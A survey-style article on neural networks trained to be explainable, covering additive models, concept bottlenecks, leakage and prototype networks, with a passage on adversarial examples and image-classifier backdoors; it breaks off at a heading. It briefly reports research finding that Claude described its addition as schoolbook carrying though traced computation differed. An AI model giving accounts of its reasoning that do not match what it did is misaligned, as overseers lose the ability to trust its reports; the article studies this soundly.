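# Neural networks trained to be explainable, and whether this makes them more secure and easier to audit

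## What it means to train a network for explanation

Explanation by design means building explainability into a neural network's architecture or training objective, so that the reasons for an answer are part of the computation that produces it. Post-hoc explanation instead applies a separate method to an ordinarily trained network to work out what it did. Researchers have tried explanation by design on medical and criminal-justice records, on photographs and, more recently, on language models. Many of them also expect it to make a network harder to attack and easier for an outsider to examine.

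### How training produces a network nobody can read

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. It repeats this layer after layer until it outputs other numbers, such as a score for each species of bird. The weights start out random, so the first scores are worthless. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers on a batch of examples. The training program uses calculus to compute the gradient of the loss, which is how much a small change in each weight would raise or lower the loss. It then nudges each weight in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats this with the next batch, often for a very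 large number of rounds.

This procedure does not reward legibility. The loss counts only errors, so any weights that produce few errors will do. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that engineers design the rules of training but not the behaviour that emerges. The result is a dense web in which each neuron (one of the summing units) connects to thousands of others, and most neurons seem to do several distinct jobs. Someone who opens the file can read every number the network uses and still not know why it mistook a sparrow for a wren.

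In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) measured how often a short rule could describe where a single weight matters. They set individual weights in small language models to zero, one at a time, and recorded where in a body of text the predictions changed. A second language model then wrote a rule describing those places, such as "a word straight after an opening quotation mark". To pass, the rule had to hold up on fresh text. Restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to recover at least three quarters of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else had to recover no more than a quarter. In Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model, 0.4% of the sampled weights passed. In a weight-sparse transformer, a language model trained so that nearly all its weights are zero, 15% of the nonzero weights passed. The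 test is narrow because it covers only when a weight matters, not what it does, and a dense network may well make sense at some level above the single weight. But the gap between the two figures comes from a choice made in training, which explanation by design tries to exploit.

### A constraint or a penalty

Post-hoc methods explain a trained network without changing it. SHAP, one of the most common, divides the credit for a single prediction among the input features. LIME fits a simple model to the network's behaviour near one input. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that influence the network's output. LIMPID, a research project at Télécom Paris on explainable image recognition, argues that such methods offer insight into a system without improving it, because the training never encouraged interpretability. The project plans to train a predictive model and an explanatory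 model together, with a loss that depends partly on the quality of the explanation.

There are two ways to build an explanation in. One is a hard constraint on the architecture, which fixes the form of the function so that no setting of the weights can depart from it. The additive model is the simplest case:

prediction = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

In a neural additive model, each input has its own curve, which anyone can plot. However long the model trains, inputs such as age and income cannot combine in a way that the plots leave out. Similar constraints apply to larger networks in concept bottleneck models, which predict named properties and compute the answer from those alone; in prototype networks, which compare an input with stored examples; and in weight-sparse transformers.

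The other way leaves the form free and charges the network for being hard to explain:

total loss = task loss + λ × explanation loss

The explanation loss is any number that grows as explanations get worse. It can count the features in use, or measure how much the explanation changes between two nearly identical inputs. The factor λ (lambda) sets how much weight training gives to explanation relative to accuracy. When λ is zero, training is ordinary. Raising λ improves the explanations but allows more errors, and an extreme value produces a well-explained model with no predictive value.

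*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses the share of training cases the model gets wrong as the task loss, and the model's size, for instance the number of leaves in a decision tree, as the explanation loss. If λ, the weight on the explanation loss, is 0.01, an extra leaf has to cut the error by at least one percentage point to justify adding it. Suppose a tree with ten leaves errs on 8% of cases and a tree with five leaves errs on 11%. Their totals are 0.18 and 0.16, so the smaller tree is better by this measure. Halving λ changes the totals to 0.130 and 0.135, which makes the larger tree better.

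The difference between a constraint and a penalty matters a lot for security, because a constraint holds on every input, including one that an attacker has constructed. A penalty only reduces the average violation over the training data, and particular inputs can still produce large violations. A constraint guarantees only the form of the computation, however. It can force an answer to pass through a number labelled "hooked beak", but it cannot make that number measure beaks. Many designs use both. CORELS, an algorithm that Rudin describes, is constrained to search only lists of if-then rules and adds a penalty for each rule.

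The label "by design" can also cover something closer to post-hoc explanation. In *Learning local discrete features in explainable-by-design convolutional neural networks*, Kaplanoglou and Diamantaras (2024) add a layer that amplifies the neuron that responds most strongly at each spot in an image. After training, they record which neurons were amplified, search those records for recurring patterns, and count how often each pattern occurs with each class. The explanation comes from these counts, while the prediction comes from the network's ordinary activations. Because the two can disagree, they have to measure how often the explanation and prediction match.

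### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithful explanations, which describe what determined the model's output, from plausible ones, which convince people. They insist on this distinction because an explanation can easily have one property without the other.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers traced the computation that the company's model Claude used to add 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum while a parallel path worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had reached the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. That method is correct, but it doesn't match the computation they had traced. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from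 explanations people had written, and learned to do sums separately.

So asking people whether an explanation looks right doesn't test whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with these highlights, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system computes its answers. A proper test has to involve the model itself, for example by erasing the words that the explanation marks as important and checking whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will pass such tests in every case, and want researchers to report how faithful explanations are for particular models, tasks and regions of input.

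### Rudin's argument and the reply to it

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes the best-known case against using post-hoc explanations for decisions that can seriously harm someone. She first argues that every separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model perfectly would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong one time in ten, and the person relying on it cannot tell when.

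Even a stand-in model that agrees with the original can explain it wrongly. COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use in parole and bail decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to it, found that their model relied on race, and alleged that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin answers that age and criminal history correlate with race in these data. A stand-in model can therefore use race to reproduce the scores even if COMPAS never uses it. Adding a stand-in also means that anyone looking for a fault has two models to troubleshoot instead of one.

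Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features, such as tables with columns for age or number of arrests. On data from Broward County, Florida, CORELS produced a model of three rules. It predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, which takes in over 130 factors. In a project on New York's electrical grid, the algorithms Rudin's team tried differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because the team could read the models, they could correct the data, which helped more than any choice of algorithm.

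Rudin also gives a reason to expect such results elsewhere. For a finite dataset, many different models are usually almost equally accurate, and she calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. This is a conjecture, and she grants that simple models can be computationally hard to find even where they exist. She also suggests a rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy a black box where an interpretable model performs as well.

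The main reply is that an accurate black box with an approximate explanation can be the better choice. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, argues philosophically that approximation alone cannot disqualify an explanation, because science constantly learns from idealised models that are false in known respects, and an interpretable model is itself a simplification of the world. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, provide quantitative evidence. Across 13 tabular datasets, they compared black boxes, an additive model fitted directly to the outcomes, and predictors built only from post-hoc explanations of the black boxes. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing).

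| Predictor | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Black box (average of four model families) | 0.917 |
| Additive model | 0.900 |
| Predictor built from SHAP explanations | 0.895 |

Selbæk and Hammer take this as mild evidence against Rudin, because the interpretable model is somewhat less accurate and the explanations convey nearly as much about the task as that model does. They add that we can't answer questions such as auditability from the numbers.

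Another result from the same experiment favours Rudin. When Selbæk and Hammer scored the SHAP-based predictor on how well it reproduced the black boxes' own outputs, it captured only about four fifths of their variance. It mostly missed interactions between features, which no additive explanation can express. An explanation can thus be nearly as good as the model at the task and still be a poor guide to what the model computes, much as in the COMPAS case. Oh's defence is explicitly about scientific discovery, where experiments eventually test a misleading explanation, whereas an explanation used at a bail hearing gets no such test.

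On tabular data, then, interpretable models usually seem to lose little or no performance. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models do lose performance where high-order interactions dominate. Such interactions are common in photographs and text, for which Rudin has much less evidence, mainly prototype networks that are about as accurate as the networks they derive from.

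Jacovi and Goldberg raise another objection, which applies even where accuracy is equal. They point out that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that somebody has to verify. Researchers once treated attention, the weighting by which a language model combines words, as a built-in explanation, but later experiments cast doubt on that. Even additive models can mislead. John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, stresses that they are not identifiable, meaning that different sets of curves can yield the same predictions, and urges restraint in calling them suitable for safety-critical use.

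### The vocabulary of attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, sorts attacks on machine learning systems by the stage of the system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A few terms from this field recur in nearly every experiment on explainable networks.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make the model err. The most dangerous attacker has full access to the model, including its weights, and can calculate how to change the pixels to raise the loss, much as training calculates how to change the weights to lower it. Adversarial training defends against such attacks by training the model on adversarial examples so that it learns to resist them. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training and later activates with a particular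 trigger, such as a small sticker in the corner of a photograph.

Gradient masking makes a network look robust because its gradients have become uninformative. Attacks that follow the gradients fail, but adversarial examples still exist and a better attack can find them. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) lists gradient masking among the most common reasons why a defence looks effective and later breaks. Developers can cause it unintentionally. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), randomness, numerical instability and operations without a proper derivative all produce it. Readable designs often force hard yes-or-no choices, which have no useful derivative, so a report that such a network withstood an attack should first be checked for gradient masking.

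### Two hopes that the definition does not secure

Kaplanoglou and Diamantaras want explainable models to let engineers debug the failures that adversarial inputs cause, much as programmers debug source code, and they expect this to improve security. LIMPID presents built-in explanation as a step towards certifying networks for critical uses. The first hope is that these models will be harder to attack, and the second is that they will be easier to audit. Both hopes could turn out to be right, but neither follows from the definition of explanation by design.

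A classifier that multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the products is as explainable as a model can be, because the list of products is a perfectly faithful explanation of the score. An attacker who knows the weights can shift every pixel by 0.02, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction raises the score. Nobody would notice the change in the picture, but the score rises by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2 points, which is enough to reverse any decision with a smaller margin. The list of products is still a faithful explanation of the new score. A model can have faithful explanations without being robust, and the reverse, because faithfulness is about how well an explanation matches the model's computation on one input, while robustness is about how much the output changes between similar inputs.

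Rudin argues that making a model transparent doesn't necessarily make it easier to manipulate, since raising a well-designed credit score should require becoming more creditworthy. That argument works where inputs are hard to change just to manipulate the result, but not for images, because pixels are easy to change.

An auditor needs more than faithful explanations. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, observe that even a precisely faithful explanation describes only the model. It can correctly report that a diagnosis rests on a certain shadow in an X-ray even if the shadow has nothing to do with the disease. An auditor also has to rule out harmful behaviour that nobody has mentioned, but many built-in explanations cover only one input at a time. If a network has a backdoor triggered by a sticker, an auditor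 can read faithful explanations for ten thousand ordinary photographs and find no mention of the sticker, because none of the photographs contains it.

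## Classifiers that decide through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model splits a classifier into two parts. The first turns a picture into a short list of numbers, one for each named property, such as wing bars or a hooked beak. The second computes the answer from that list and has no other access to the picture. Anyone who reads the list should therefore see everything the answer depends on. Much of the research since 2020 has been about whether that is true.

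Classifiers that decide through named concepts existed before 2020, but ordinary networks had overtaken them in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the design with a method that works for almost any network. The method resizes one layer to have one neuron per concept, and adds a loss that trains each neuron to match the value of its concept.

### Two parts and three ways to train them

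If x is the picture, c the list of concept values and y the answer, the model computes

c = g(x), then y = f(c)

The part g is usually a large image network, and f is small, often a single layer of weights. Training needs pictures that people have annotated with both the answer and the concepts. The concept loss grows as g's estimates depart from the annotated concepts, and the task loss grows as f's answers depart from the correct ones. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using these losses:

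- Independent training fits g to the annotated concepts, and separately fits f to predict answers from the annotated concepts. The part f receives g's estimates only once the model is in use.
- Sequential training fits g first, freezes it, and then fits f to g's estimates, so that f can adapt to g's usual mistakes.
- Joint training fits both parts at once, to minimise task loss + λ × concept loss.

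With a very large λ, the weight on the concept loss, joint training approaches sequential training.

Suppose g gives a photograph 0.9 for wing bars and 0.2 for a hooked beak, and f has to choose between two species.

| Species | Weight on wing bars | Weight on hooked beak | Score with beak at 0.2 | Score with beak at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −1 | 1.80 − 0.20 = 1.60 | 1.80 − 1.00 = 0.80 |
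| B | 0.5 | 3 | 0.45 + 0.60 = 1.05 | 0.45 + 3.00 = 3.45 |

Species A wins by 1.60 to 1.05. A birdwatcher can see why from the list: the wing bars favour A, and B would need a hooked beak, which g has rated unlikely. If she sees a hooked beak in the photograph, she can change the 0.2 to 1 and have f recompute the scores, and B then wins by 3.45 to 0.80. This correction is called an intervention. An ordinary network has no number for the beak that she could correct. An auditor can also see from the weights that a hooked beak always counts against A, even in photographs nobody has tested. But the weights don't show how g arrived at 0.2, and g is as opaque as any other image network.

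The same photograph shows why a small λ is risky in joint training. If the bird is a B with wing bars and a hooked beak, the task loss (here the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right species) is about 1.0. The concept losses add up to about 1.7, nearly all of it from the beak. They make up most of the total loss when λ is 1, but less than 2% when λ is 0.01. Training with the smaller λ therefore does little to correct the beak prediction as long as the species is right.

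### Knees, birds and swapped backgrounds

Koh and colleagues tested the design on 36,369 knee X-rays, which radiologists grade for arthritis on a four-step scale, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. They also tested it on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 yes-or-no concepts. They measured error as the root mean square error for the knees, which is roughly how many grades a typical prediction is off by, and as the share of wrong answers for the birds.

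| Model | Knee X-rays | Birds | Birds on swapped backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 48.2% |

On the knee task, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. On the bird task, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by between two and seven percentage points. The bottleneck models identified about 97% of the bird concepts correctly. When Koh and colleagues tried to recover the same concepts from the ordinary network after training, they got about 91% right, which favours training with the concepts over looking for them later.

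Interventions also worked, at least with a simulated expert who never made a mistake. Supplying the true value of just two concepts cut the knee error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model gained most when the expert supplied all ten, because its f had been trained on true concept values. But in a joint knee model with λ at 0.01, replacing the estimates with the true values made the answers slightly worse, an early sign that interventions don't always help.

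For the last column of the table, Koh and colleagues cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background. During training each species had its own kind of background, so that all robins might appear against the sky, and for the test they shuffled the pairing. The ordinary network had learned to use the background and misclassified nearly two thirds of the test pictures, while the bottleneck models misclassified about half. Koh and colleagues attribute the difference to many species sharing a concept such as black wings, which means g is trained on each concept against many backgrounds and the background becomes a poor clue. They called this a toy experiment and did not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, later compared matched models under other kinds of change to the picture and found no inherent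 gain in robustness from a bottleneck.

### How extra information gets through

A concept bottleneck model can learn to tell cats from dogs using only the concepts "fur" and "tail", even though cats and dogs have both. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) explain how this happens through leakage in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*. The concept predictor, g, can rate fur slightly above tail for cats and tail slightly above fur for dogs, and the label predictor, f, can learn to compare the two ratings. Leakage means that the concept values carry information about the answer that isn't part of what the concepts mean.

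Suppose two species, C and D, both have wing bars and hooked beaks. Joint training may settle on a g that gives C 0.95 for wing bars and 0.90 for the beak, and gives D 0.90 and 0.95. By any normal standard g has every concept right, and the birdwatcher reads "wing bars, hooked beak" for both species. If f has weights of (20, −20) for C and (−20, 20) for D, a photograph of C scores 1 for C and −1 for D, a photograph of D scores the opposite, and the model never confuses them. But if the birdwatcher correctly confirms the beak on a photograph of C by raising 0.90 to 1, C's score falls to 19 − 20 = −1, D's rises to 1, and the model wrongly switches to D.

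Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found joint models doing this on the knee X-rays. They trained models with a single concept each and compared them with a predictor that received the true value of that concept. The predictor's error was between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept, while the joint models' errors were between 0.44 and 0.50, almost as low as with all ten concepts. An estimate of bone spurs cannot be more useful than the true record unless it also carries other information. The errors of sequential and independent models were much closer to the predictor's, which suggested that joint training was the cause.

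Concept predictions can carry information beyond the named concepts even when the network that makes them, g, was not trained to help with the final task. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment on handwritten digits with no fours or fives. The researchers trained g on two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", which were both false for every picture. They then froze g and trained a second network, f, to tell odd digits from even ones using g's outputs. If those outputs had carried only the two concepts, f could have done no better than the 50% expected from guessing, but it reached 69%. The probability that g assigns to "four" depends on how far a digit lies from g's boundary for fours, so it varies in a regular way even among other digits, and f can use that pattern.

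Leakage makes the explanation unfaithful, even though the model did compute its answer from 0.95 and 0.90. People read the explanation as "it has a hooked beak", but the hooked beak had no part in the choice between C and D. Havasi and colleagues add that a supervisor can never be sure whether a concept value is high because the property is present or because the value encodes something else. In their tests, sequential and joint models still got answers wrong after someone had supplied every true concept, because the corrections removed the leaked information that f had learned to rely on.

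Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace all this to the concept loss, which requires each neuron to contain enough information to recover its concept but allows it to contain other information too. In the worst case, a neuron could encode the entire picture and still satisfy the loss.

### Closing the leak, and what it costs

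The obvious remedy is to round the concept values. A model with hard concepts passes only zeros and ones to f, while a model with soft concepts passes the unrounded values. With hard concepts, C and D both become (1, 1), and the difference between 0.95 and 0.90 disappears. Rounding is only a partial remedy, because Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a good deal about simple data. Two other remedies did worse in their tests. Adding unlabelled neurons to hold the missing information left the named ones impure, and forcing the concepts to be uncorrelated still let them recover any concept from any other's neurons. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes toy data whose concepts were uninformative by design. Rounding reduced accuracy to chance, the correct result for such concepts, but averaging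 many unrounded predictions brought back some of the leaked information.

Havasi and colleagues give two reasons why hard concepts lose accuracy. The list of concepts may lack something the answer depends on, and a g that estimates each concept separately cannot represent that fur and scales exclude each other. To address the second problem, they had g estimate the concepts one after another, using the earlier estimates to make each new one. On the bird photographs, this model identified the species correctly 81.7% of the time, compared with 82.7% for the best soft model, and got all 112 concepts right in 81% of photographs, compared with 48%. Their timings suggest that training took roughly five times as long. To address missing concepts, they added a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no values, which the user can leave out when an answer has to rest on named concepts alone.

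Almudévar and colleagues keep soft values but add a penalty that grows with the distance between a neuron's value and a fixed value set only by the concept's label. The penalty pushes other information out of the neuron.

*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) tested six of these designs, three hard and three soft, on the bird dataset and on two collections of photographs whose concepts are parts of objects.

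| Dataset | Hard concepts | Soft concepts | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| Pascal-Part | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |
| PartImageNet | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |

The hard models showed almost no leakage on any of the three datasets, and on the birds they lost no accuracy. PartImageNet has only 40 concepts for 158 classes, and even a predictor that receives the true concepts reaches only about 12% accuracy. The soft models predict 98% or 99% of its concepts correctly, but their task accuracy is about 60 points higher than the concepts can account for. A developer who reported only the two usual figures, concept accuracy and task accuracy, would seem to have an excellent interpretable model. The penalty of Almudévar and colleagues gave the best task accuracy on the birds and on Pascal-Part, but their model got only 72% and 77% of the concepts right, while the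 others got about 96%.

A model can also have a low leakage score because it bypasses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four architectures by how much more a concept estimate reveals about the answer than the true concept does. The basic model scores 0.052, and two designs with richer concept representations score about 0.1. A fourth design scores 0.002, but only because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts.

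### A defence of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that researchers should let in information from outside the named concepts and control where it goes, instead of trying to exclude it. Outside benchmarks, concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and a model limited to the listed concepts will be too inaccurate to use. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes training f to respond properly to corrections by adding an extra loss, the task loss computed with all concepts set to their true values.

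To test it, Espinosa Zarlenga kept only 22 of the bird concepts and gave the model 500 unnamed neurons beside them. It identified 73% of the birds, compared with 48% for an independently trained model without the extra neurons, and it also responded well to corrections. The two models recognised the concepts about equally well. For each species, they shared an average of 4.3 of their five largest weights, close to the 4.5 shared by two independently trained models that differ only in their random starting points.

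This is a good argument for a user who wants accurate answers and the ability to correct them, but a weaker one for an auditor. The extra 25 points come from information that the named concepts lack, and comparing the five largest weights doesn't show how much 500 smaller ones contribute together. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that if the list of concepts is incomplete, even a leak-free model explains its answers only partially. But a leak-free model with too few concepts, though often wrong about the bird, still fully explains how f reached its answer, which a leaky model doesn't.

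The claim about corrections has also needed revision. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), point out that the extra loss covers only the case in which someone corrects every concept, whereas real users will correct a few. They trained bird models with 50 concepts, corrected these in 512 random orders, and looked for any point at which the average loss was higher than before the first correction. With the extra loss, 91% of the orders contained such a point. Adding a further loss, which penalises any single correction that makes matters worse, reduced this to 51%, and accuracy stayed at about 78%. Correct information could still raise the average loss, but only slightly. At the worst point the rise was 0.0004, compared with 0.0054 without the further loss.

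### Whether "beak" measures beaks

A concept value can be free of leakage and still be based on the wrong part of the image. Margeloiu and colleagues found that saliency maps for the bird model's wing concept covered the whole bird, though they suspected that the maps themselves might be part of the reason. For their six models, Alshami and colleagues used a common attribution method to measure how much of the evidence for a concept lay inside the region annotators had marked for it. The averages were 26–40% for the birds, 11–17% for PartImageNet, and 6–7% for Pascal-Part. Another method raised the figures for the birds to 53–68%, but those for the other two datasets stayed low.

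A test that depends less on such maps uses synthetic pictures of birds in which one attribute of a species has been exchanged for another. The models detected the new attribute in only 28% to 34% of cases, which is worse than chance. Alshami and colleagues take this as a sign that the models memorise a fixed set of concepts for each species. The annotations encourage this, because Koh and colleagues had cleaned up noisy labels by majority vote, so that if most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as having them. A network trained on such labels can recognise the crow first and then infer that its wings are black, although the architecture is supposed to guarantee that it identifies the attributes before the species.

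### Bottlenecks without hand labels

Annotating thousands of pictures with a hundred concepts each is expensive, and in many fields nobody has done it. Later designs replace the annotators with CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on images and their captions so that a picture and a matching text receive similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026) describes two of these designs, the label-free and the post-hoc bottleneck. CLIP turns the picture into an embedding of 512 numbers and also turns each concept name into an embedding. The concept's score depends on how far the picture's embedding points in the direction of the name's. A single layer of weights then computes the answer from the scores. The post-hoc bottleneck gets its name from being added to an existing network, but the answer still passes through the concepts,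 so this is explanation by design. A third design starts by grouping similar fragments of the training images, without naming them.

The three designs classified between 70% and 78% of undamaged pictures correctly, both on the birds and on the thousand classes of ImageNet. A linear classifier that used the same CLIP embeddings without concepts was more accurate than all three.

The meaning of the concepts becomes less reliable. Koh and colleagues' model learned each concept from annotators' labels, but here "hooked beak" means whatever CLIP associates with the phrase, and no label corrects it. Having many concepts makes this worse. The label-free and post-hoc models that Zhang, Prasse and their colleagues ran on ImageNet have 4,589 concepts, each a weighted sum of the same 512 numbers. One can generally recover all 512 numbers from that many sums, so the bottleneck removes no information.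 *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves that if the classes are linearly separable in the embedding, a number of random directions proportional to its dimension will very probably keep them separable. A developer could thus replace the concept names with nonsense and lose little accuracy. The paper proposes a tree of smaller decisions, each with only a few concepts of its own, so that random concepts no longer suffice.

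Another way to check for leakage is to shuffle the concept labels among the training images and retrain the model, as *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) did. The shuffled labels carry no information about the images, so a model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should do no better than chance, which is 10% accuracy with ten classes. A label-free model leaked strongly, while the new design, which models how concepts depend on one another, showed no sign of leakage.

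Some recent models discover their concepts with a sparse autoencoder and name them afterwards. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each embedding as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Alshami and colleagues tested three of these models and two others that need no concept labels. All five scored low on whether a concept picks out similar-looking regions across images. The results on whether each concept has a single meaning depended on the measure. When a language model described the regions in words, all five appeared to mix several meanings in one concept. When Alshami and colleagues compared the regions visually, most concepts appeared to have one meaning, as participants in earlier user studies had reported.

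## Image classifiers that point to their evidence

A concept bottleneck needs someone to supply a list of named concepts, whereas prototype networks and B-cos networks need only pictures labelled with their class. A prototype network explains its answer by matching patches of the photograph to similar patches of training photographs. For example, it may show that a bird is probably a red-bellied woodpecker because part of its photograph resembles part of a training photograph. B-cos networks show which pixels produced the score.

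### How a prototype network classifies a picture

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet, on which most later designs build. It classifies a photograph in four steps:

1. An ordinary image network, the encoder, turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid. Each cell holds a few hundred numbers that describe one patch of the picture.
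2. The network measures the distance d between each cell and each prototype, which is a stored list of the same length. It converts the distance into a similarity score, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the score finite.
3. For each prototype, it keeps the highest score in the grid and the place where that score occurred.
4. It multiplies these scores by weights and adds them up for each class. The class with the highest total wins.

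If ε is 0.0001, a patch at a squared distance of 1 scores about 0.7, a patch at 0.01 scores 4.6, and a perfect match scores 9.2. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the head of a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.499 against a stored woodpecker head, and its wing scored 4.392 against a stored wing. With a weight of 1 on each, the two matches add 10.891 to the total for that species. The bird model has ten prototypes for each of its 200 species, or 2,000 in all.

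Training adds two terms to the task loss. The first is smaller when each training picture has a patch close to a prototype of its own class, and the second is smaller when its patches are far from the prototypes of other classes. At first, a prototype is a list of numbers that need not match any real picture. A step called projection then replaces each prototype with the encoding of the nearest patch from a training picture of the same class. Chen and colleagues prove that if projection moves the prototypes only slightly, confident correct predictions don't change. A last round of training adjusts the weights between prototypes and classes, and pushes the weights between each prototype and the classes it doesn't belong to towards zero. The model then relies less on reasoning such as "this is not a wren, so it must be a sparrow".

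Adding prototypes to six image networks had effects on their accuracy on cropped bird photographs ranging from a gain of 2.9 percentage points to a loss of 3.5. Adding up the scores of three such models gave an accuracy of 84.8%. Rudin, whose case for readable image classifiers rests mainly on such results, is a co-author.

The explanation is part of the computation, because the similarity scores a reader sees are the ones the network adds up. But the encoder that produces these scores is opaque, like the concept predictor in a concept bottleneck model.

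### PIP-Net and ProtoViT

ProtoPNet's training encourages pictures of the same class to share prototypes, whether or not the shared parts look alike. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the risk with a toy task in which pictures in one class contain a sun or a dog and pictures in the other contain neither. A network can solve it by encoding suns and dogs alike and using one prototype for both.

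PIP-Net tries to prevent this before it learns the classes. The training program makes two copies of each picture, altered mildly enough that a person would still see the same things in both. The loss falls when the network assigns corresponding patches in the two copies to the same prototype. Another loss term requires every prototype to appear in each batch, since otherwise the network could assign every patch to one prototype. The network then learns sparse, nonnegative weights, so each prototype present in a picture adds to the scores of the classes it supports.

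On the birds, PIP-Net reached 84.3% accuracy with 495 prototypes, compared with 79.2% for a ProtoPNet with 2,000. Only about four prototypes typically counted towards the predicted species. Nauta and colleagues also checked whether the ten patches that best match a prototype show the same body part. The resulting purity score was 0.93 for PIP-Net and 0.46 for ProtoPNet. Much of the difference comes from a newer encoder, since PIP-Net scored 0.65 with the same type of encoder as ProtoPNet.

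A scoring sheet can also give every class a score near zero, which lets PIP-Net abstain on unfamiliar pictures. A model trained on cats and dogs, with thresholds set to accept 95% of pet photographs, accepted only 0.9% of car photographs and 12.9% of bird photographs. This ability may not carry over to other tasks. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) trained PIP-Nets on skin lesions and bone X-rays, and these models accepted about 65% of bird photographs as familiar.

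PIP-Net has no projection step. Its prototypes are neurons, and after training a program finds the patches that activate each neuron most and uses them to illustrate it. Ma, Donnelly and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers*, criticise other networks for omitting projection, because without it the nearest real patch can be arbitrarily far from the prototype it is supposed to illustrate.

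Their own design, ProtoViT, keeps projection but uses a vision transformer as its encoder, which divides the picture into patches and updates each patch's numbers with information from the others. A ProtoViT prototype consists of up to four small pieces that can move relative to one another, so it can match a wing whether it is folded or spread. The network pairs the best-matching piece and patch, sets both aside, and looks for the next pair close to the last. A penalty keeps the pieces of a prototype similar to one another, and training drops pieces that do not fit. Each piece contributes a similarity of at most 1, so a perfect match scores 4. With two of the three transformers that Ma and colleagues tried, ProtoViT reached 85.4% and 85.8% accuracy on the birds, compared with 84.3% and 84.0% for the same transformers without prototypes.

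Mixing information between patches makes the highlighted locations less reliable, because the numbers for a patch over the bird's head may partly describe its tail or the background. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this and note that deep convolutional encoders, the kind ProtoPNet uses, have the same problem. On a benchmark that tests how stable highlighted locations are under adversarial attacks, the measure of location change was 22% for ProtoViT and 24% for ProtoPNet. PixPNet, another variant, limits the region of the picture that each patch can draw on.

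### B-cos networks

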